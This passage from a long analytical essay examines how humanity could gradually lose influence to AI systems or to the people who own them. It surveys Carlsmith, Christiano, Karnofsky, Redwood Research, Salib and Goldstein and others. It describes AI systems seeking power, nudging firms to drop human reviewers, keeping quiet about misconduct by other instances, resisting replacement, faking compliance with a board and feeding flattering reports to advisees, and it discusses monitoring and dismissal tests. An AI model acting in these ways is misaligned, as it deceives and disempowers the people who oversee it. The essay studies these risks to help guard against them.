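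Although Christiano describes gradual change, he wrote in the comments that an outright takeover might come only about a year after people lost the ability to steer. His mechanism doesn't require that timing, but he wasn't predicting decades of slow drift.

### Why anyone would deploy such systems

Carlsmith asks why a company would deploy a system that is going to seek power against the company's wishes, when companies have good reasons not to. A cleaning robot that kills the cat won't sell. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes cost the company about $20 billion directly, and more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith therefore considers the dangerous systems to be the ones that perform well in every test and that companies find hard to turn down.

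His argument is about systems that make plans to reach objectives, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best people at some powerful task, such as science or political strategy. Such a system needn't be human-level AI, because it could excel at one of these tasks and be poor at most other work. The argument has six steps, and he gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

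| Claim about the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, together causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
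| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. When he tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. The figures are most useful for finding where people disagree. Someone who grants the first three claims and accepts his other numbers would put the chance of permanent disempowerment at 0.65 × 0.40, or 26%.

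Carlsmith's main argument about incentives is that planning is useful. Running a factory or a scientific project means choosing actions for their later effects, so customers will pay for systems that can do it. Such systems might also be the cheapest to build, even if customers didn't care about planning. He compares this to people who want tables ending up with flammable ones because no other wood is affordable. A company could instead split a chief executive's job among narrow systems, with one proposing plans, another predicting earnings and a third checking legality. None of them would be trying to run the company. But together they might still plan like a single agent, and having people review each step would slow the work.

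Carlsmith explains why people would take the risk by imagining that scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees don't care about people but will design vaccines in return for food and entertainment. When a pandemic arrives, somebody will use the chimpanzees, and politicians and companies that refuse will lose to those that don't. Each decision may carry only a small risk, and the person who makes it gets the benefit while everyone shares the danger. Carlsmith concedes that similar pressures exist in the drug industry, where regulation and liability have kept safety standards from collapsing.

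Power-seeking AI systems could disempower humanity without any single system becoming dominant. He notes that no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in it. Many AI systems could likewise compete with one another and still leave people with no say. He also distinguishes seeking power from getting it, since systems would face rivals, security measures and people using other AI systems to stop them.

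Carlsmith takes his 65% for the first claim from forecasts that he mentions but doesn't defend, and he says he hasn't thought much about the last claim. His fourth claim also doesn't fit a slow, lawful shift well. He acknowledges that a system could gain power by selling valuable goods and services, but a system that did this well might never cause a trillion dollars of visible damage. His total therefore leaves out part of the risk in Christiano's quieter ending.

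### Numbers instead of superior ability

The AI systems Carlsmith describes outperform the best people at something important. Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that AI systems with ordinary human skills could also be dangerous if their numbers and resources rivalled humanity's. He compares them to a vast and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down human civilisation using only the internet. Such a population would be a threat even without a physical presence on Earth.

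The number of AI systems could grow quickly because the systems would earn money. Their owners could spend it on more computers to run more copies, and some copies could research how to run more of them on the same machines. Karnofsky thinks the AI systems' economy could become at least as large as the human one. He expects firms to do much of this themselves, by deploying AI systems everywhere because it is profitable.

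His essay openly assumes the claim that most needs proof, which is that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. It then considers who would win, so it is an argument about how much is at stake. The chip-based headcounts described earlier make the numbers believable, but a large workforce doesn't necessarily act together. Human workers vastly outnumber employers and seldom do.

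Karnofsky's reply to the claim that rival companies' systems would balance one another has the same gap. He says a balance of power won't help if the systems share goals that differ from people's and are willing to cooperate, since the outcome would then depend on the total power of the AI systems compared with that of people. That follows, but whether the systems would cooperate is the point in dispute. A balance would protect people if some capable systems reliably worked for them. Christiano thought that people would probably manage to build AI systems that help defend them from other AI systems, at least for a long time. If every developer's training had the same flaw, though, rivalry would mainly protect the systems from each other rather than protect people.

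### What limits on each instance can do

An insurer that caps each payment at $5,000 limits what one instance of a model can do, but on this view the relevant unit is the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that every instance shares. Mallen and Shlegeris use "an AI" in this sense. If training has put an aim into the weights, every instance has it. If that aim is for the model to stay in use, an instance gives up very little when it ends, because the other instances keep running.

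Nor would the instances need to communicate. Suppose 10,000 firms ask the same model whether to keep their human reviewers, and each answer leans slightly towards letting them go. Every instance has stayed within its task and has no authority to dismiss anyone, but the model now has more influence in many of those firms. (Whether current models lean this way is a question for experiments.)

Limits help much more if a system's aims are short-term. A model that cares only about its score on the present task has no use for influence next year. Redwood Research expects that such a model would probably report misconduct if a company used it to check another instance's work, since hiding the misconduct would bring it no benefit. A model that wanted to stay deployed might keep quiet, because a report could lead the company to withdraw both instances. The same cap or checking arrangement could therefore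 work well with one model and badly with another, and the company might not know which kind of model it had.

Small limits also force a system to act many times to achieve anything, which gives people more chances to notice. The insurer's reviewers see 2.5% of claims. If they recognise one in ten of the altered claims they see, each altered claim has a 0.25% chance of being recognised. With 800 altered claims a day, the chance that they recognise at least one is 1 − 0.9975<sup>800</sup>, or about 86%. They may put it down to an ordinary error. But if they trace it to the model, shared weights help the developer, who can retrain or withdraw every instance at once.

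Carlsmith similarly argues for limits, using the example of a contractor called Bob. Bob wants money, but his client pays him for his work, keeps him away from the company's bank account and can rely on the law if he steals. Most of economic life runs on arrangements like this between people whose aims differ. They work because Bob is about as capable as the people watching him, and because the client can hire somebody else. A firm that has replaced its claims handlers with a model will find it harder to hire somebody else, even if the model is no more capable than they were.

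### Whether early failures would warn people

The strongest reason for optimism may be that weaker systems would misbehave clumsily first. A lab would catch a model lying or trying to get resources it wasn't supposed to have, and the world would have time to respond. Carlsmith agrees that such *warning shots* are likely and would be valuable evidence. Karnofsky expects them too, but observes that revolutions also have warning signs, and that people can still go quickly from peace to fighting when they see a chance to win.

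However, a developer that recognises a problem may still be unable to fix it. If developers penalise a model for every lie they detect, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable models would also make fewer obvious mistakes, so a fall in incidents could mean either that training had improved or that the models had become better at judging what people notice. In an essay, Redwood Research describes three options for a developer in a race: deploy a model that it knows has a fault, train against the warning signs and risk hiding the fault, or fall behind. It argues that without the race, it would not be exceptionally difficult to avoid training away the evidence, though a developer might then keep finding the same problem.

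Carlsmith uses climate change as a comparison. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions continued because many countries and companies gained from them. He also gives examples of restraint. Accidents led countries such as the United States to build less nuclear power, perhaps less than they should have, and societies have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. A frightening AI failure could similarly lead to recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on certain systems. He expects enough from such responses to put the chance of a trillion-dollar failure growing into general disempowerment at only 40%.

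Those responses would come more readily after a theft or a crash than after a gradual loss of influence. In Christiano's account, if people succeed in stopping small failures, there may be no medium-sized one to frighten them into larger reforms. And if the systems gain influence through good advice and reliable work, there may be very few failures to stop. People would then have to look for the loss of influence directly, by testing whether they could still overrule or replace a system that had given them no cause for complaint.

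## The view that the influence goes to the people who own the systems

On this view, AI systems are equipment, and the influence that workers lose passes to owners, executives and rulers. An insurer's board that can overrule and replace its AI systems hasn't lost influence to them. It has probably gained some, because the systems can't strike, resign or talk to a journalist, as the claims handlers they replaced could.

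In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) illustrates this view with a television cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt gains supreme power over the United States. He takes the yogurt to stand for the human elite that AI will make powerful, whereas most viewers would take it to stand for AI. He describes the pressing problem as "Humans vs Humans". He calls his own scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

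### How owners come to need fewer people

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, share the premise of Kulveit and colleagues that companies and governments treat people well partly because they need their work and taxes. If machines brought in the money instead, companies and governments would lose much of their incentive to invest in people. Drago and Laine call this loss the *intelligence curse*, after the "resource curse", economists' explanation for why many countries rich in oil or minerals have poor citizens.

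A government might still provide schools, for example, because parents want them, but it would no longer get a better-paid and more taxable workforce in return. Drago and Laine make this point against people who expect teaching to survive because parents prefer human teachers. They argue that the preference may last while the incentive to pay for it disappears. But parents also vote, so the argument depends on how much votes protect people who are no longer useful to the economy.

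The full curse requires AI and robots that do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people, which is well beyond human-level AI. Workers could lose leverage much sooner. Drago and Laine expect large office-based firms to automate from the bottom up, which they call pyramid replacement. A firm first hires fewer graduates, then none. It uses a recession or a bad quarter to lay off its remaining junior staff, and then lays off managers until only the top executives are left. Unions, regulators and sceptical investors could slow this down. But graduates the firm never hired can't strike, and a strike by the remaining managers would have little effect if the AI agents under them kept working.

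Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, adds a reason for firms to favour machines even when people would cost the same. Employees who learn new skills on the job can demand higher pay, because other firms want those skills too. A firm that spends its training budget on AI avoids that risk. (It may run into a different one if the supplier of the AI raises its price.)

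Drago and Laine also expect money to buy more than it does now. A billionaire who wants to cure a disease has to identify outstanding scientists, which is difficult, and the best ones may prefer to work on something else. Once a developer has trained an outstanding AI scientist, anyone who can afford the chips can have a copy and choose what it works on. Investors might finance hundreds of companies run by AI agents without looking for founders. Drago and Laine fear that people who own capital when this happens will keep their advantage permanently, since nobody could overtake them through talent. They acknowledge that AI currently makes it easier to start a company. Owners could still lose their fortunes to other owners, but that wouldn't help anyone who started with nothing.

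Myerson is more concerned with who runs large organisations. He divides workers into "networkers", who could do their jobs from home during the covid-19 pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present. Nineteenth-century motors replaced muscles, but electric communication made human brains more useful, and far more people found work handling information in large organisations. Myerson suggests that this educated middle class may have helped democracy to spread. AI threatens the networkers' jobs in particular. By making administration cheaper, it could lead to larger organisations directed by fewer people.

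Myerson warns that such a concentration of global power could undermine political institutions unless people reinforce those institutions' local foundations. Caretakers would keep some leverage, but mostly over the places where they work. A nurses' strike can close a hospital, but if the hospital belongs to a chain of 300, the nurses may need to organise in most of the others before the owners feel much pressure. Myerson calls all current predictions about AI's disruptive social effects informed speculation, and his historical argument is a broad comparison that would be hard to test.

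### Fewer accomplices

A ruler who wants to ignore an election result needs the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and clerks. Suppose the plan requires 100 officials and each has a 5% chance of openly refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. If AI systems did most of the work and the plan required only ten officials, the chance would be 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. Real officials watch one another, so one refusal may set off many more, or general obedience may silence the doubters, but a ruler with AI workers still has fewer people to persuade.

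This is a narrower claim than the intelligence curse. It doesn't require mass unemployment, or even a fall in the labour share, because a government could automate a few crucial offices while everyone else kept working. It also applies to lawful decisions. A minister could abolish a benefit, or a chief executive could close a profitable factory, without persuading the staff who would once have delayed the decision.

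Automation could also make a coup harder. Drago and Laine point out that fewer people would have to agree before an AI army acted, but that its designers could write limits on its use into its code, whereas human armies rely largely on social norms. They don't know which effect would be larger. Much would depend on who could change the code, and the engineers who maintained it might gain the leverage that soldiers had lost.

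Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, which found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition AI, and that the purchases helped to quell it. The technology made the police more effective, but the police still had to cooperate. This supports the claim that rulers will buy such tools when people resist their rule, but it doesn't show that rulers can do without accomplices.

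### Which owners gain

"The owners" are several groups with conflicting interests. In an example set in 2030, Drago and Laine suppose that AI can do a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. The insurer's model does the work of 1,600 claims handlers, who would cost $80 million a year at $50,000 each. At $10,000 per handler replaced, the model costs $16 million a year, a saving of $64 million. Competition determines who gets that saving.

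- If only one developer sells a good enough model, it can wait until the insurer has let its staff go and then raise its price to nearly $80 million. It could charge even more for as long as the insurer would need to recruit new people.
- If several developers sell equally good models, the price stays near $16 million and the insurer's shareholders can keep the $64 million.
- If rival insurers make the same saving and compete by cutting premiums, most of the money goes to policyholders.

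Owners therefore gain most where something keeps competitors out. Carvalho expects governments to help keep them out. He argues that the United States will try to stay ahead of China by exempting leading AI developers from rules on land, energy and data, helping to finance them, limiting competition between them and guarding their secrets. Government backing would let the developers borrow cheaply and buy up energy suppliers, chipmakers and firms that sell AI applications. He thinks this could happen step by step, without a conspiracy or much political attention.

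Carvalho suggests that developers in that position could harm a company, or a whole country, by denying it access to AI that it had come to rely on, much as strikers now withhold their labor. They might also secretly degrade the service, which the victim would find hard to prove. A government that had lost income tax from displaced workers would need tax from the developers instead, and this would give the developers a say in what it funded.

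Drago and Laine propose watching public revenue for signs of this dependence. By their figures, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's public revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They would conclude that the intelligence curse was taking hold if a diverse economy's revenue came to depend on AI companies more in the way an oil producer's depends on oil. But revenue would shift in the same way in a country that taxed AI companies heavily and spent the money on its citizens, so other evidence is needed to tell whom the state serves.

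Carvalho concedes that developers will have far less power to coerce anyone if human-level AI proves inexpensive to build and run. He finished his paper days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Customers can already use cheaper models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, for work that doesn't need the best one. If human-level AI does prove inexpensive, profits might go to companies that sell AI applications, as profits from the internet went more to Google and Amazon than to the firms that built its infrastructure.

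But competition between developers wouldn't give workers their leverage back. Carvalho argues that even a feudal lord depended on peasants to grow his food and on a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to run his estate, whereas an owner with capable robots might depend on nobody. He imagines a family that converts its car factory to make household robots, which then grow the family's food and do its chores. The family no longer sells cars or pays wages, so the government has no transactions to tax.

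This is the least convincing part of his scenario. The family would still need chips, metals and spare parts from other people, and a government can tax land or factories whether or not their owner sells anything. His broader argument would still hold if owners needed other owners and hardly anyone else.

Carvalho also expects people's abilities to decline, which would strengthen the owners' position. In 2023 Google DeepMind's coding system went from matching the median competitor in programming contests to beating 85% of competitors. Carvalho suggests that students who hear this may decide not to learn programming, and that if enough of them do, the same system might beat 95% of the next generation without improving. His percentages are illustrative, and students might equally learn to work with the system. But if he is right, workers couldn't easily recover their leverage by leaving an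 automated firm and competing with it.

### Whether owners can direct what they own

Drago and Laine think people will probably control the organisations that gain from AI, "at least for a while". In the last stage of their account of the corporate pyramid, which they call their most speculative, some boards replace chief executives with AI because the executives forget things and can't follow everything a company does. A board that meets once a month is open to the same criticism, so human control may not last.

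The view that owners gain influence, the view that competition drives the shift and the view that AI systems seek influence all predict automated decisions and fewer people in charge. They differ on what would happen if the owners wanted something else. If the owners have the influence, their systems follow the new instructions and the owners can afford the result. If competition has taken it from them, the systems still follow the instructions, but the company loses customers until the owners change their minds. If the AI systems have it, they report success to the owners but change little.

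Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes investors in this last position, whose advisers persuade them that their money is changing the world. An investor might give $50 million a year to fight malaria and keep whichever AI adviser makes her most satisfied with the results. Developers who train advisers to satisfy clients would then favour encouraging reports, whether or not fewer people fall ill. The adviser needn't want influence for itself. The investor would still have every legal right over her money, but she would no longer decide what it achieves.

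She could protect herself by judging the adviser on results that it doesn't report, for example by paying a separate team to test blood samples in 50 random villages. She could also ask models from rival developers to criticise the adviser's plans, which would help unless they shared the same fault. Both precautions cost money and are easier for malaria than for a vague aim such as better government.

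Shareholders have never understood most of what their companies do, but they still have some control. Someone with shares in an airline can't fly a plane or plan a route, but can vote against the directors or sell the shares. This control depends on auditors, analysts, journalists and judges, who find things out on the shareholder's behalf. It would be much weaker if AI systems with the same fault did all those jobs. A ruler who had replaced his accomplices with AI systems would have a worse version of the problem, because the officials who might have refused his orders were also the people who could have told him that a system wasn't carrying them out.

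An owner who depends on a system's advice loses little if the advice is honest, just as a patient who always follows a good doctor's recommendations still gets treatment that suits her own wishes. Better alignment therefore strengthens the position of owners, including those whom everyone else has reason to fear. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which is mainly about much faster change, lists takeover by AI and takeover by the people who control it as separate dangers, and preventing the first could leave the second just as likely.

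### Telling the cases apart

An organisation chart would look the same whoever has the influence. A board could learn more by using its powers and checking the results against records that the AI system doesn't produce, such as bank statements or interviews with customers.

| What the board tries | If the board has the influence | If competition has taken it | If the AI system has it |
|---|---|---|---|
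| Dismissing the system | Another model or new staff take over at a bearable cost | The company manages without it but loses business to rivals | Delays and unexplained failures persuade the board to give up |
| Changing its instructions | Independent records confirm the change | Records confirm the change, and sales then fall | The system reports the change, but independent records don't confirm it |
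| Redirecting its earnings | The money buys what the board wanted | Low prices have left little money to redirect | The money moves, but the system's advice still determines what it buys |

The insurer's board might order the model to pay every claim under $500 without investigation, against the model's advice. Bank records would soon show whether it had complied. An order to treat customers fairly would be a much worse test, because the board would probably have to ask the model whether it was doing so.

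The results could also be mixed. The insurer may be able to stop using the model, while only the developer can retrain it and shareholders receive the profits. The influence is then divided among them, and the developer's share grows if the insurer has no other model to switch to. If the insurer tried to stop using the model and failed, that wouldn't by itself show that the model had aims of its own, because replacing any large computer system causes delays and 1,600 experienced claims handlers would be hard to find in any year.

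Passing the dismissal test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an influence-seeking system would obey if it expected the board to replace it for disobedience. A pass shows that the board has control under present conditions, but not that it would keep control once replacing the system became impractical. This is a reason to repeat the test as dependence on the system grows.

Redirecting the earnings makes sense as a test only because the law assigns them to a person or a company. If the law let an AI system keep what it earned, the board might have no right to the money, even if the system had been honest about everything it did.

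## The view that AI systems can hold property and bargain under human law

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that the law let capable AI systems own property, keep what they earn, make contracts and sue, which they think would make people safer. On this view, growing AI wealth needn't be a disaster, because AI systems that prosper by trading would have something to lose if they fought.

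The economist Robin Hanson made an older case for relying on law in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog. He argues that most people who had to move abroad would care less about whether the locals shared their values than about finding work, buying things cheaply and being safe from theft. While robots are about as capable as people, Hanson would want them to be law-abiding and as productive as possible, since that makes them better trading partners. Once robots are far more capable, people would be like pensioners abroad, with savings to spend but few skills to sell, and would depend on robots respecting their property. Hanson thinks people could prosper if the laws protecting them were the same ones the robots used to keep the peace among themselves.

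This requires less of developers than giving AI systems human values, but the systems still need a reason to obey the law, and Salib and Goldstein try to provide one.

### The conflict as a prisoner's dilemma

The argument concerns AI systems with roughly human abilities that make long-term plans and have goals partly at odds with people's. Under current law, a system's owner can copy, retrain or delete it at will. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals would prefer one that shares 80%, so it will replace the first system. A system that understands this has reason to resist.

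Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side can "attack", which means permanently stopping the other from pursuing its goals, or "ignore", which means leaving the other alone. For people, attacking includes shutting an AI system down or retraining it. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked.

| | People attack | People ignore |
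|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI systems ignore | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave them alone, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. They therefore attack in both cases. People face the same payoffs, so they attack too, and both sides end up with 1,000 when each could have had 3,000.

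In Salib and Goldstein's game, only the order of the payoffs matters. That order rests on the assumptions that the winner takes what the loser had, that fighting destroys resources, and that attacking is better than being attacked. They acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game. They also treat all people as one player and all AI systems as another, and they count routine software replacement as an act of war. Counting replacement this way makes sense only if the system has lasting aims that replacement would defeat.

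Threatening AI systems with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect deletion. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein find it fragile. If exploiting obedient AI systems were worth 5,000 and the right guaranteed the systems 1,500 of that, people would keep 3,500. The systems would obey because fighting would get them only 1,000, and people would exploit them because leaving them alone would get people only 3,000. But if exploiting obedient systems were worth only 3,999, the bargain would fail. Giving the systems the 1,000 they could get by fighting would leave people with 2,999, less than they would get by leaving the systems alone. People would also be tempted to repeal the right later, since everything it gives the AI systems comes out of people's share.

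### How contracts would change the payoffs

Trade can make both sides better off. In Salib and Goldstein's example of an ordinary sale, the buyer and seller each gain 3 if both keep their word. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5, as does a seller who takes the money and doesn't deliver. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade, and each is left with 1. If a court makes cheats pay damages, cheating is worth only 2, and both do better by keeping their word.

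An AI system with contract rights could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. At present, its owner could break such a promise or confiscate the payment. For contract rights to work, the system would therefore also need property rights and the right to sue anyone who damages it or its belongings. A contract not to overthrow humanity would be useless, because no court would remain to enforce it after a breach. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on a great many small contracts.

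One sale yields only 3, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack ends trade. A trader who keeps selling has 5,001 after 1,667 sales.

This calculation treats a sale in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just increase the number of sales needed. With heavy enough discounting, though, no number of sales is enough. If each sale is worth 0.1% less to a trader than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is worth more. With these payoffs, trade is worth more than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06% per sale. The payoffs are illustrative, so this doesn't refute the argument, but it does show how much the argument depends on both sides expecting to trade for a long time. An AI system that expected people to withdraw its rights soon would have little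 reason to wait for later gains.

Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking first, so the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant these rights early, while people could still dominate AI systems easily, because giving up that advantage would be a credible sign of peaceful intent.

Proponents of this view also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. None of these cases involved a trading partner that could copy itself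 or learn to do everything the other side did.

### Whether people would have anything to sell

Trade keeps the peace between people and AI systems only while people have something to offer. People could sell land and minerals for a time, but after that they would have to sell their work to AI systems that might be better at all of it.

Salib and Goldstein's answer is comparative advantage. Alice, a tax lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI system that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better with robots, because controlling the robots would tie up chips it could use for something more valuable.

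Bargaining under human law works only if human workers don't use up whatever the AI systems are short of. People need energy to live, but not AI chips. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. If Alice could finish her return in five minutes, she would pay Betty no more than about $83 for the hour. Salib and Goldstein expect strong pressure in the opposite direction, since a more capable AI system loses more by spending its chips on minor tasks. But a more capable system may also need fewer chips for those tasks, and nobody can say in advance which effect would be larger.

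They conclude that rights matter only for AI systems of middling power. People can control weaker systems without granting them rights, and a system that could defeat humanity with almost no losses would have no reason to trade. They write that if the first candidates for rights are that powerful, "We are dead either way." They concede that rights could make matters worse if a middling system used its earnings to become that powerful. To prevent this, they would deny AI systems any right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private. They would also forbid AI systems to invest in weapons or political influence.

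### Companies owned by people and run by AI

A less radical proposal leaves ownership with people. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with the problem of identifying which AI system caused an accident. In the paper's example, someone asks an assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI calls, because the connection has been running partly through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility.

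Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or *A-corp*. Like an ordinary company, it would hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. AI systems would run it, and its human owners would have to identify themselves. The managing system would hold a secure digital key to spend the company's money or sign contracts. It could also issue narrower permissions to others, such as letting a particular instance make purchases of up to $100. Whatever an AI system did with the company's credentials would legally be the company's act, so the company couldn't escape blame by saying that an instance had exceeded its instructions.

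The owners would normally risk only what they had invested. If someone put $50,000 into an A-corp and it caused $200,000 of damage, the victims could recover the $50,000 but usually not the other $150,000. Arbel and colleagues would keep the exceptions that already apply to companies. A court could make the owner pay the rest if, for example, the owner had deliberately underfunded the company, mixed its money with personal money, used it for fraud or ordered the harmful act.

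Damages would also affect the AI managers by using up money and computing power they needed for their own goals. Arbel and colleagues expect this to make managers careful about which systems they trust with the keys, and expect badly run A-corps to go bankrupt. This holds if the managers have goals that need resources and expect to keep using the company's assets. But the owner might take all the profits as dividends. Arbel and colleagues suggest that some owners would find it worthwhile to give the managers a kind of salary by letting them use part of the company's assets for their own purposes.

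One objection to A-corps is that, if successful, they would hasten gradual disempowerment by putting a large part of the economy under AI control. Defenders of the proposal reply that the profits from automation have to go somewhere, and that without A-corps the money may well go to the few companies that develop AI. They add that governments could tax A-corps and give the revenue to displaced workers or to everyone. People would still have the vote, and could keep AI out of critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record. They could also require developers to train models in different ways, so that the models didn't all end up with the same goals.

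This answers the complaint about inequality well, but it is a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, who doubt that votes would still influence governments once they no longer needed people's work. The A-corp makes it easier to see who owns an AI-run business, but it doesn't show that the owner controls the business.

### Whether property rights would last

Peace between people and AI systems could also leave people with very little. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40% to each side, and both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. If the AI systems' chance of winning rose to 90%, war would be worth 72% to them and 8% to people. Both sides would still prefer peace, but people might have to accept a share only slightly above 8%.

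AI systems could reach that position without breaking any contracts. Suppose they started with 1% of all wealth, reinvested nearly everything they earned, and grew richer by 20% a year. People would own the other 99%, and their wealth would grow by 3% a year because they spend most of their income. After 30 years, the AI systems would own about half of all wealth. People would be more than twice as rich as when they started, so few of them may feel that anything has gone wrong. Salib and Goldstein aren't much worried about granting rights too soon, because they expect people to unite against AI systems that do something frightening. But AI systems that gain their wealth through 30 years of honest trade might never do anything that frightens people into uniting.

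Wealth can also buy political influence, which is part of the feedback between business and government that worries Kulveit and colleagues. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes limits on corporate political speech to break the connection. Salib and Goldstein want to ban AI spending for political influence for the same purpose, but the ban could be hard to apply to A-corps in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* (2010) that corporations may spend without limit on independent political advertising, and A-corps would probably claim the same freedom.

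The rules that protect people's own holdings would then be open to change. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2025) questions the hope that people could live as a rentier class, contributing little but collecting most of the AI economy's surplus because they own its capital. He grants that this is possible, and perhaps close to the best outcome from a purely human point of view, but he doesn't think ownership will keep people in charge. Property depends on enforcement. A landlord can collect rent because a court will order a tenant to pay and officials will carry out the order. If AI systems did the work of the courts, the police and the landlord's own agent, she would rely on them to side with her against other AI systems that could make better use of the land.

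Hanson's idea of shared law is the most direct reply. AI systems would need secure property to trade with one another, and a system that helped rob people would weaken the rules protecting its own wealth. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that profit from the legal order to defend it against those that don't. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship often have secure property despite little or no say in politics, because a country that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of dealing with them.

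That last comparison is reassuring only while people still have something to offer. A pensioner who spends but doesn't work is a less valuable partner than a foreign carmaker, and the law can take one group's property while protecting everyone else's. Salib and Goldstein mention that the Portuguese Inquisition singled out rich merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their assets. Portugal didn't abolish property, but foreign merchants grew reluctant to trade with Portuguese partners because they couldn't recover a debt once the Inquisition had imprisoned the debtor. AI systems that did a lot of business with people would have a similar reason to object to confiscation. If they traded mostly with one another, confiscating human property would harm them much less, particularly if it were done through a lawful tax that applied only to people.

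### The law in late 2026

No jurisdiction appears to let an AI system own property in its own name. Salib and Goldstein write that under American law, an AI system has no rights or duties and belongs to whoever created it. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic person" for some robots, but the European Union has not adopted it.

Several American states have pre-emptively banned legal personhood for AI systems. The first bans came in Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that Tennessee's legislature passed a similar bill in 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts Tennessee as the fourth state with such a law, out of twelve where legislators have introduced bills since 2022, although The Regulatory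 Review still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in late June. Oklahoma's House approved a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. In September, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed a ban that would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

Sponsors of these bills have mainly worried about blame. Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* reports that Cody Maynard, who introduced Oklahoma's bill, told reporters that without it a company might blame its AI for a self-driving car crash. The Regulatory Review objects that the laws are premature and settle the question permanently, but a later legislature could repeal them.

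State bans on AI personhood do little to stop AI systems from controlling money. Idaho's and Utah's prevent government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, but someone in either state can still own a company and follow an AI system's advice on every decision. Delaware, where many American companies register, requires a corporation's directors to be human. Other kinds of company have looser rules, and some legal scholars argue that software could already run one. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations governed by software that automatically carries out members' votes, although Tennessee also denies personhood to AI.

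Ohio's pending bill might go further. It would deny AI systems legal rights as managers as well as property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. Depending on its wording, the bill could rule out the A-corp, which needs an AI manager but not an AI owner.

Anyone who has the key to a digital wallet can spend what is in it, so no company is needed. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account, and the chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the wallet. A trustee could likewise hold money and spend it as an AI system recommended. The trustee would be the legal owner and could refuse any payment, but nobody could tell from the bank records whether she would ever refuse one.

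## The view that people will notice the shift and correct it

A trustee who has approved every payment an AI system recommended can still refuse the next one. The boards of the insurer and the freight company can also change course, at least for now. Critics of the idea of gradual disempowerment expect people in this position to notice what they are losing and act in time. Some argue that trustworthy AI advisers could warn people and help them respond. Others point to slow organisations and an unwilling public, and would expect much the same result even if the advisers were useless.

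### Why well-aligned AI might protect people's influence

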